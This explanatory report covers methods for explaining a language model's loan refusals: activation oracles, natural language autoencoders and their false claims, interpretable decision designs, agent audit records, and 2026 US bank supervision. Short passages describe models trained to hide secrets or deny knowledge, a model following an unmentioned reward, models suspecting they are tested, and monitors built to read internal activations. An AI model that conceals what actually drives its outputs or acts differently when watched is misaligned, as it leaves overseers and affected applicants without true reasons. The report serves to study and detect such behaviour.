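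The prompt to the oracle contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer of the oracle's network, the software changes the activations *h* at each placeholder to

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

where *v* is an activation from the original model and ‖*v*‖ is its length. The scaling makes the added part as long as *h*, whichever layer *v* came from. The oracle then writes its answer token by token. Our lender could insert the activations from the third paragraph and ask what the model had concluded about the applicant.

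The main tests used models with secrets that didn't appear in the text. Some models hinted at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. But the oracles often guessed wrongly, and they answered even when they had little evidence, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

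In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training questions and used activations from several layers. The oracles' score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, though the team reports that they "still hallucinate frequently". Asking the same question repeatedly helps identify the better answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers per item and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of items had one.

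*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) recommends having the oracle score each possible answer directly when the answers can be listed in advance. The lender could list the illness, the length of the gap and the applicant's tone, but the oracle would then have to choose among these even if the real reason was something else.

An oracle can also answer correctly without having found the model's conclusion. It may reconstruct part of the letter from the activations and infer from that text that the writer is unreliable. The lender could not tell from the answer whether the inference was the oracle's or the model's.

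### Describing activations without a question

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, explain a model's activations without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover *h* from those paragraphs alone.

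Training starts with texts cut off at random points. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each one and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end, and the two copies learn from these summaries. In the next stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that the reconstructor can turn back into something close to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. If *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the usual score is

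1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The first stage scored about 0.3–0.4 and the second 0.6–0.8.

The verbaliser receives no question about a particular concept, so it has no cue to repeat. If its description mentioned unreliability without such a cue, that would be better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about unreliability. But the reward depends only on the reconstruction, so a description can score well without being true.

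### How often the descriptions are false

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open-weight models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims, which made up more than half of the words in the descriptions. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names.

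A reader who saw only one of these descriptions could still identify properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, 79–86% of the time, and could pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The paper's own training method reduced the share of unsupported claims to 61–73% and kept most of the descriptions' usefulness.

These figures don't directly measure the error rate for the claim our lender cares about. If the model had concluded that the applicant was unreliable, an accurate description of that conclusion could still count as unsupported, because it isn't in the letter. The test covers claims that someone can check against the text. Claims about the model's conclusions could be more or less accurate.

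Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details. Given a text about a Korean dynasty, a description might correctly mention the dynasty but name a king who wasn't in the text. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The unreliability of details is a problem for a lender, because the law requires specific reasons. "Health and hardship" might be a safe reading of the third paragraph's activations, but a notice would need something more like "the illness you gave as the reason for your gap in work".

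The reconstructor can't reliably separate true claims from false ones either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a description could be used to identify its own activation among 40 candidates. Accurate descriptions succeeded 95.0% of the time, and versions with one falsified claim succeeded 94.9% of the time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

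Checking facts during training helps to some extent. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for accurate claims at the end of training, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which also reduces false statements.

### Present in the activations, or a cause of the answer

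Even a true description of a model's activation may report something that made no difference to the decision. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) calls a claim faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and explicitly leaves out whether the claim describes what the model goes on to compute. A legal statement of reasons must also describe what the model goes on to compute, because it has to identify what affected the refusal.

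Bazzani and Mossing tested this more directly. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 questions with a mark beside each correct answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. They removed the misleading mark and asked again to establish whether it had caused the model's mistake. They then had another language model infer whether the mark was the cause from the tool's description of the activation at the mark. Its performance stopped improving after the first fifth of the tool's training, and better designs did not help.

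Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. In one experiment, activation-based tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. A lender that wants to know whether an illness mentioned in an applicant's file affected the decision should therefore still rerun the model on the file with the illness removed.

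### Anthropic's assessment in December 2026

In a December 3 statement on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey explains why these tools have become important despite their errors. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on translation tools, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

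One reason for the shift to internal evidence is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable of this than its earlier models. If lenders use such models, the written reasoning may reveal less about why each loan was refused, and lenders will have more need to examine the model's internal workings.

Anthropic uses its monitors to look for misconduct by its models, so a false alarm mainly wastes an investigator's time. If a lender used such tools to explain a refusal, the applicant would receive any false sentence in the letter as the lender's own statement. If the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence against misconduct, they are hardly reliable enough to be the lender's only source of reasons.

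### Can an inferred concept be a principal reason?

Suppose good evidence shows that the model refused the loan because it inferred that our applicant was unreliable. Under Regulation B's commentary, the stated reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". It is reasonable to argue that unreliability was one of them, since a credit officer who refused the loan for that reason would have considered it.

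The better reading is probably that the factor was the applicant's explanation for the gap in work, and the inference was how it counted against them. Lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against an applicant. The CFPB's withdrawn example about professions supports this reading, since the lender had to name the profession but not the income it implied.

A lender in the United States might therefore need to give no more than "the explanation you gave for your gap in work" as its reason. Adding "which our system took as a sign that you were unreliable" would give the applicant much more to contest. But a cautious lawyer would leave those words out, because they would make an otherwise accurate notice false if the system had not made that inference.

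European law gives a stronger reason to disclose the inference. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the explanation must be good enough for the person to contest the decision, and our applicant can't dispute an inference about their character without being told that the model made one.

### How many concepts to disclose

Neither system requires a lender to disclose every concept that influenced the result. US notices give the principal reasons, customarily no more than four, and the Court of Justice calls for concise explanations. A 600-token file can activate over 100,000 of a model's internal features, so the lender has to group them and rank the groups by their effect on the result.

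Concepts are hard to rank when one leads to another. In the hypothetical test from the previous section, removing the third paragraph raised the log-odds of approval by 2.14, and holding "unreliable" at its average level raised them by 1.73. Doing both raised them by 2.22, far less than 3.87, the sum of the separate effects. The paragraph and the inference "unreliable" are mostly the same reason at two stages of the computation. If the notice listed them separately, they would take two of the four places and might push out card utilisation.

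### How much error the law would accept

No rule discussed so far sets an acceptable error rate. Regulation B excuses inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical errors if the lender has procedures reasonably designed to avoid them. A lender that knows its tool often produces false claims would struggle to argue that another false claim was inadvertent.

The requirement appears to be demanding. Suppose an oracle explained refusals as accurately as Bauer and colleagues' filtered oracle named secret words. Out of 1,000 refusals, it would explain 194, about 11 of them wrongly, and the lender would need another method for the other 806. If a notice contained four such reasons, each with an independent 94.3% chance of being right, all four would be right 79% of the time. About one notice in five would therefore contain at least one false reason.

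US federal judges can consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. A court would probably also look at the evidence for the particular refusal. A description that a rerun and an intervention had both confirmed would be much easier to defend than one supported only by the tool's good score.

### When the evidence reveals a protected characteristic

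The tools are quite good at finding personal characteristics. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B usually judged a writer's age group and native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the writing itself. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle recovered a user's gender from models trained to deny knowing it. US credit law bans discrimination by age, sex and national origin, and native language often indicates national origin.

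Such an inference can affect what a model does. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In a case where it replied in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began and suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The team later found faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

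If a description of our applicant's file mentions national origin, the tool may have invented it. National origin may also be present in the activations without affecting the verdict, as race apparently was in the mortgage experiments with Gemma 3. The lender needs to test whether it affected the verdict by changing the cues in the file or neutralising the concept inside the model. If it did, the lender has to decide the application again without that influence, because rewording the notice will not solve the problem. The lender also has to check whether the same model has refused other people in the same way.

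Using the tool to look for discrimination creates a written record about somebody's health or origin, and that record may be false. In Europe, producing it may itself count as processing sensitive data and need its own legal justification. These are better reasons for caution than the fear that a search could produce evidence for a lawsuit. A lender that avoids searching out of that fear leaves any discrimination in place, and an applicant or regulator could still find it by comparing outcomes.

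### Who can read the activations

All this requires the model's weights, the numbers its developer adjusted in training. A lender that uses a commercial model through an online interface receives text and sometimes token probabilities, but never the activations. There are three ways around this.

| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The lender | It can repeat any test on the exact version it used | It needs specialist staff, and its choice of models is limited |
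| Explanation from the provider | The company that made the model | It can cover closed commercial models | The lender cannot check the internal evidence |
| Inspection | An auditor or a court's expert | The examiner is independent | It is too slow and expensive for routine refusals |

With an open-weight model, the lender can often start from existing tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for several open models, and Anthropic has put a public demonstration of its improved Jacobian lens online for another, Qwen3.6-27B. If no suitable tool exists, the lender can train one. Training an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on one high-end chip, and the main stage of training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 chips. Running an autoencoder is slow because each activation takes around 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to describe, so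 describing every token of our applicant's 600-token file would take about 300,000 tokens.

A provider could do this work for its customers, since it has the weights and may already have the tools. But it has a commercial interest in the result, because it could lose customers if its model is found to penalise illness. Its duty under the AI Act to help the lender depends on the state of the art. The lender can partly protect itself by testing the provider's explanation. If the provider reports that the illness caused the refusal, removing the illness from the input should make approval more likely, and the lender can check this through the ordinary interface.

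An auditor or a court's expert could examine the weights on the provider's premises, much as an authority can examine a trade secret without disclosing it to the applicant. For this to work, the lender must have kept the complete input, the model's reasoning and answer, and the version number, and the provider must still have the old weights. The lender doesn't need to store the activations, because anyone with the same weights and text can recalculate them with small rounding differences. This arrangement suits an investigation into thousands of refusals better than a dispute over one phone contract.

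### Writing the explanation

The case for letting a tool write the individual's explanation is that the tool may report a conclusion that appears neither in the file nor in the model's stated reasoning. An autoencoder's descriptions can also be tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations, which made odd answers much more common.

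Our lender could similarly change "unreliable" to "recovering from an illness" and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. If it did, that would be strong evidence that the claim affected the decision, though a similar edit to a planned rhyme succeeded only about half the time. The lender would also have to test every claim it wanted to use, so it would be relying on the tests and using the tool only for a draft.

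Without such tests, the case against copying these descriptions into a lender's notices is very strong. Doing so would replace the model's unverified account of itself with one from another model, which is also unverified. The descriptions are fluent but often false in their details, and they don't show which of their contents affected the verdict. The applicant cannot check them.

### Checking an explanation from another source

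Errors in the tool's descriptions matter less if the lender uses them to check reasons it found by attribution or by rerunning the model on an edited file. Rerunning can test only the changes that somebody thinks of, and a description may suggest another change to try. If the draft notice lists card utilisation and time in the job, but descriptions at several tokens mention illness, the lender can test whether illness affected the decision.

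Suppose illness affected 100 of a lender's 10,000 refusals. The tool flags 70 of these, along with 4% of the other 9,900, which makes 466 flags. Only 15% of the flags are right, so a flag alone is not enough reason to change a notice. But the lender could test each flagged file 200 times, half with the illness and half without. That would take 93,200 tests, compared with 2 million for all the refusals.

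The other 30 cases would go unnoticed, so a clean result doesn't prove that a notice is complete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a similar failure when they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In one scenario, this suspicion appeared more often in the model's written reasoning than in the descriptions, apparently because the team had sampled only 50 tokens from a very long response.

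Before paying for the activation-to-text tool, a lender should also compare it with a cheaper option. Another language model could read the file, the stated reasoning and the draft notice, and suggest what the notice might have left out. It would not need access to the weights, and based on the evidence that Bazzani and Mossing cite, it might predict the effect of an edit just as well. The tool is worth the extra cost only if it finds influences that the second model misses and that reruns then confirm.

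## Designing decisions that can be explained

The methods described so far are attempts to explain a decision that a language model has already made. A lender could instead give the model a smaller job, such as reading the letter, and leave the decision to a rule or a person. Most of the reruns and interventions described in the previous sections would then be unnecessary.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

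The idea comes from a dispute about conventional models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to using a model that nobody can follow and explaining its decisions afterwards. Such an explanation can't match the model completely, because if it did, the lender could use the explanation to decide and wouldn't need the model. If it matches the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and nobody knows which ones they are.

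Rudin also argued that lenders can avoid this without losing much accuracy. When the data are a table of meaningful items, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. A few rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

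The objection about the missing 10% applies most strongly to explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's do. A tested counterfactual, such as "We would have approved the loan at 50% utilisation", can be true even if it leaves out nearly everything else about the model, because it doesn't try to imitate the model.

Others dispute the claim about accuracy. FinRegLab (2026) lists fewer mistaken denials and fewer loans to people who cannot repay among the benefits of machine learning in credit, but it also warns of greater technical complexity. If a simpler model wrongly refuses an applicant, a clear explanation doesn't make the decision right. This supports using boosted trees instead of scorecards, but it doesn't support using language models, which predicted repayment worse than boosted trees in the LendingClub test.

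Rudin's claim about accuracy also concerned data in tables, but our applicant has written a letter, which a person or a machine has to read. The designs below use a black box to read the letter but are meant to keep the black box out of the decision.

### Extracting facts for a scorecard

The lender first lists the facts it wants from the letter and the form each must take, such as the months in which the gap in work began and ended. The language model fills in the list and copies the sentence it relied on for each fact. If a fact isn't in the letter, the model must enter "not stated". Ordinary software then checks that the copied sentences appear in the letter and calculates the length of the gap from the dates. The scorecard receives that length and nothing else from the letter.

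The cause of the gap is not on the list, so the illness cannot lower the applicant's score. Mentioning it could still affect the extraction, for example by making the model misread a date. The lender can test for this by deleting the mention of the illness and running the extraction again. The dates should stay the same.

This example adds a fifth factor, the gap in work, to the scorecard from the section on US law. A gap of up to six months earns 30 points, and a gap of more than a year earns none. The pass mark is now 210.

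| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Income | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Gap in work, read correctly as 4 months | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| Gap in work, misread as 14 months | 0 | 38 | 38 |

The applicant fails with either 145 or 115 points. But the misreading moves the gap from fourth to first among the reasons, so the notice would lead with something that never happened. For an applicant with 185 points on the other four factors, the same mistake would turn a pass into a refusal.

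Once the facts are in the table, the lender can explain the rest of the decision exactly, including how many points each fact earned, how far the total fell short and which changes would have been enough.

The lender still can't explain why the model wrote 14 instead of 4, but it hardly needs to. The letter contains the right answer, so anyone can, with some effort, find and correct the mistake without knowing what caused it. If the model gets each of five facts right 98% of the time, independently, it will make at least one error on about 960 of every 10,000 letters. The lender could ask applicants to check the extracted facts before scoring. It should also compare error rates between groups, since a model may misread letters in non-native English more often.

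This approach works only if the fields contain facts. If one of them is "employment: stable or unstable", the lender can report exactly how many points the applicant lost for unstable employment, but not why the model chose "unstable". The model may have relied on the length of the employment gap, the illness or the tone of the letter. It is then making part of the decision, which is easy to overlook because the number of points is exact. To test a field, the lender can have two employees fill it in for the same 200 letters without consulting each other. If they agree on nearly all of them, the field probably records a fact, but if they agree on only 140, it records a judgment.

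### Grading criteria under a published rule

A lender may want a judgment about a letter, such as whether it properly accounts for the gap. In that case, the model can grade the letter and its enclosures against fixed criteria, and a rule the lender has published combines the grades.

Suppose the lender does this for borderline applications, including our applicant's. It uses three criteria: whether the letter accounts for the whole gap, whether documents support the dates, and whether the letter agrees with the employment record. Written descriptions define what earns 0, 1 or 2 on each. The model grades each criterion in a separate session, so that a poor impression on one doesn't affect the others. The lender approves the loan if the grades add up to at least 4 and none is 0.

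There are only 27 possible combinations of grades, of which 7 lead to approval, so the lender can publish the complete list. Our applicant gets 2 for accounting for the gap, 0 for documents and 1 for agreement with the record. The total is 3, and the lender refuses the loan. Raising the grade for documents to 1 would have secured the loan. Raising the grade for agreement to 2 would not, because the grade for documents would still be 0. The lender can be certain of both statements without rerunning the model. The notice can give the reason as "no documents supporting the dates of your gap in work", so the applicant knows what to send next time.

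The opaque part of the decision is now how the model assigns the grades. A 0 for documents is easy to check if the applicant enclosed none, but there is no certain answer to whether the letter deserves a 1 or a 2 for agreement. The lender can have people grade a sample and measure how often the model's grades match theirs, and an applicant who disputes a grade can ask for a person to redo it, but neither step shows why the model gave that grade.

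A grade can also carry information that does not belong in it. This problem occurs in concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2020. These networks first predict named concepts, then use only those concepts to predict the outcome. If the concept scores can take any value, they can also encode other information, which researchers call leakage. Similarly, an applicant's tone could lead a language model to lower all three grades slightly. Whole-number grades leave less room for this than decimals, and the lender can test for it by rewriting the letter in a different tone with the same facts and checking that the grades stay the same.

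Publishing the rule encourages applicants to write letters that score well. This is a problem if the rule rewards polished wording, but much less of one if it rewards enclosing a payslip.

### Recommending to a person who decides

The third design keeps the language model's overall assessment of the file but gives the decision to a credit officer. The officer first reads the file, including the letter, and records a provisional decision with reasons. The software shows the model's recommendation only after the officer has recorded this decision. The officer then makes the final decision and, if it differs from the provisional one, notes why.

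Under this procedure, the lender can say exactly what the officer read, what the model recommended and when, and which reasons the officer wrote down. It still can't say exactly how the officer or the model reached a conclusion. Officers may be unaware of what influenced them, like the shoppers choosing stockings, and the procedure doesn't show why the model recommended "refuse: unstable employment."

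The provisional decision still shows where that opacity matters. Suppose officers' provisional decisions differ from the recommendation in 200 of 1,000 files, and the officers change their minds in 120 of those. The recommendation probably changed the outcome in those 120 files, so the lender has to find out what produced it, for instance by rerunning the model on altered files. In the other 880, the officer's original reasons still stand. If officers see the recommendation first, the lender can't separate the two groups. If they then nearly always follow recommendations to refuse, the recommendation may itself count as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

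The drawback is that an officer who reads every file properly saves little time by using the model, which then serves mainly as a second opinion. A lender under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop the provisional decision, even though it is the most useful part of the record.

### What the limits cost in accuracy

The first two designs ignore facts that are not on the list and qualities that nobody grades, so they may predict less well than a model free to use the whole letter. Studies of text classification suggest that the loss can be small. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built a layer of named concepts into language models that classify texts. These classifiers were competitive with conventional ones and sometimes better. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2025), Feng and colleagues had a language model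 propose concepts and judge whether each case showed them, then fitted a simple model to the answers. This method outperformed other interpretable methods and, in some settings, black-box models.

Lending is a harder test because an applicant's letter contains only hints about whether they will repay, while a film review usually makes clear whether the writer liked the film.

In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024) trained BERT, an early language model, to distinguish repaid LendingClub loans from defaulted ones using the borrowers' descriptions. They then added its score to the ordinary inputs of a boosted-tree model. Predictions improved, so the text contained useful information. But the boosted-tree model received that information as a single opaque number, which seemed to reflect the borrowers' writing style as well as their circumstances and the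 loan's purpose. Using a list of facts from the text instead would keep the loan's purpose but remove the style. This may reduce accuracy, but a lender has good reason to avoid penalising people for how they write, which can depend on their education or native language.

A lender can measure this loss on its own past loans. It fits one scorer without the letters, one with the facts extracted from them, and one with an opaque score for each whole letter. If their AUCs are 0.730, 0.736 and 0.741, the facts retain about 55% of what the letters add, and using them to get a checkable explanation lowers the AUC by 0.005. Whether the explanation justifies that loss is a business decision, which the lender can base on this measurement.

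### Justification instead of a causal account

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that looking for what caused an output is mostly the wrong approach for consumers. Heborrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. Explanation methods describe discovery, but a refused applicant needs justification: the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

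The main analogy is with judges. Nobody expects a judgment to report which neurons fired or how the judge's mind wandered, yet explanation methods often offer something similar. A judge also can't just write that an expert has settled the matter, even if courts rarely depart from expert opinions. Likewise, a bank that relies on a credit score should have to give its own reasons. Górski adds that lawyers in earlier studies did not know how to interpret texts with the influential words highlighted by software, and calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction".

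Attribution does leave out justification, because an applicant can't learn from a 54% share for card utilisation why utilisation should count at all. Justification also gives the applicant a legal standard to appeal to. As Górski notes, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's financial and economic circumstances. A lender would find it hard to defend an inference about character from the tone of a letter under that requirement.

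A justification can be sound and still hide the real cause of a decision, such as our applicant's illness. Górski accepts that a judge's stated reasons may differ from the biases and intuitions behind the decision. But courts treat those influences as relevant. Parties can have a biased judge removed, however well the judge would have written the judgment. The cause of a refusal also matters in discrimination law, and both Regulation B's "actually considered" and the Court of Justice's "actually applied" require decision-makers to identify it.

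The danger grows if the lender automates the justification. Górski suggests that language models could write it from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against the models' errors. The rules might catch a false figure, but not a true one that had nothing to do with the refusal. Veldanda's experiment showed that models can easily justify either outcome.

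A lender therefore needs to establish the reason for a refusal and then ask whether it can defend that reason. With a scorecard or a published rule, these are a single task, because the rule that produced the refusal is also the rule the lender has to justify. The rule covers every step except the extraction or grading.

### Records for agents that take many steps

An AI agent may fetch a credit report, pass the letter to a second agent for a summary, search the web for the employer and then recommend refusing a loan. The words "unstable employment" may first appear three steps before the recommendation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a loan decision that nobody can audit as an example of a transparency failure.

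Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call the record that a lender would need "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. For our applicant's loan, it would have to include at least the following:

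| Record for each step | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| The complete text the model received | What the model could have relied on |
| The source and version of every document | Whether the data were correct and about the right person |
| The model version, instructions and settings | Whether anyone can repeat the step |
| The model's output and any tool it called | What the agent did next |
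| The permission under which the tool ran | Who had authorised the action |
| What one agent passed to another | Where a fact disappeared or changed |

If the letter describes a gap of four months and the second agent's summary describes a gap of fourteen months, the lender can use the last row to locate the mistake, correct the summary and run the remaining steps again. It also needs the stored results of each search, because the web page about the employer may have changed since.

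The records show what text the model was given, but not which parts of it influenced the output. For example, the model may have written "unstable employment" without being influenced by an article about job cuts at the applicant's employer, even though the article was in its input. With complete records, the lender can test this by repeating that one step many times without the article, which is much easier than guessing where to intervene in the whole chain.

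Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends capturing all this in the software that runs the agent, which handles every input before the model does and every tool call before it takes effect. The records should go into storage that the agent cannot rewrite. Relying on the model's supplier for these records is risky, because OpenAI by default keeps API data for only 30 days. A US applicant has 60 days to ask for reasons that the notice left out, and Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application for 25 months.

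Even good records may not be enough. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compared how much of a standard decision record different kinds of system could fill in. Fixed rules could fill in all of it, combinations of rules and machine learning part of it, and machine learning alone very little. The scheme did not work for agents, because the decision is spread over many steps, the evidence is scattered and it is unclear who is responsible. The comparison was analytical and did not test working systems, but it supports using an agent to gather the file and a fixed rule to make the decision.

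### What bank supervisors expected in 2026

In April, three US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), excludes generative AI and AI agents from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under the general expectations that apply to them.

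In each design described above, the language model is the hardest part to explain, and the exclusion puts it outside the guidance. A scorecard fitted to past loans is in scope as a model, but the language model that supplies its facts is not. A design that uses graded criteria may be entirely out of scope, because the guidance also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

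According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC had already named "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI, and it expected that banks might use generative AI more widely for material financial decisions.

The OCC announced a framework for its examiners on November 4 in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the US government's new term for AI. The framework, OCC (2026), covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative AI and agents. It advises examiners to consider the consequences of a failure, the degree of human oversight and how much authority the system has, rather than how sophisticated the technology is. By that standard, a model that only drafts letters needs much lighter controls than one that refuses loans.

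*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a framework that treats explainability as one of several factors in classifying a system's risk. The framework distinguishes a person who approves each output before the bank uses it from one who monitors the system and can step in. It also states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, though AI's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. The framework creates no new requirements, and almost all of it describes what a bank "may" do.

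State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guide to inspecting banks' use of AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the regulators' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. The guide covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026). Canada appears to be going further. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that banks and insurers there had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions.

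Better Markets (2026), a US non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the federal exclusion of generative AI reversed. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group also criticised the November framework for not addressing the risk that AI rejects creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group has called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. Because ECOA already requires accurate reasons, a standard for testing whether those reasons are true would be more useful than this guarantee to an examiner who has a bank's notices and its model's output.
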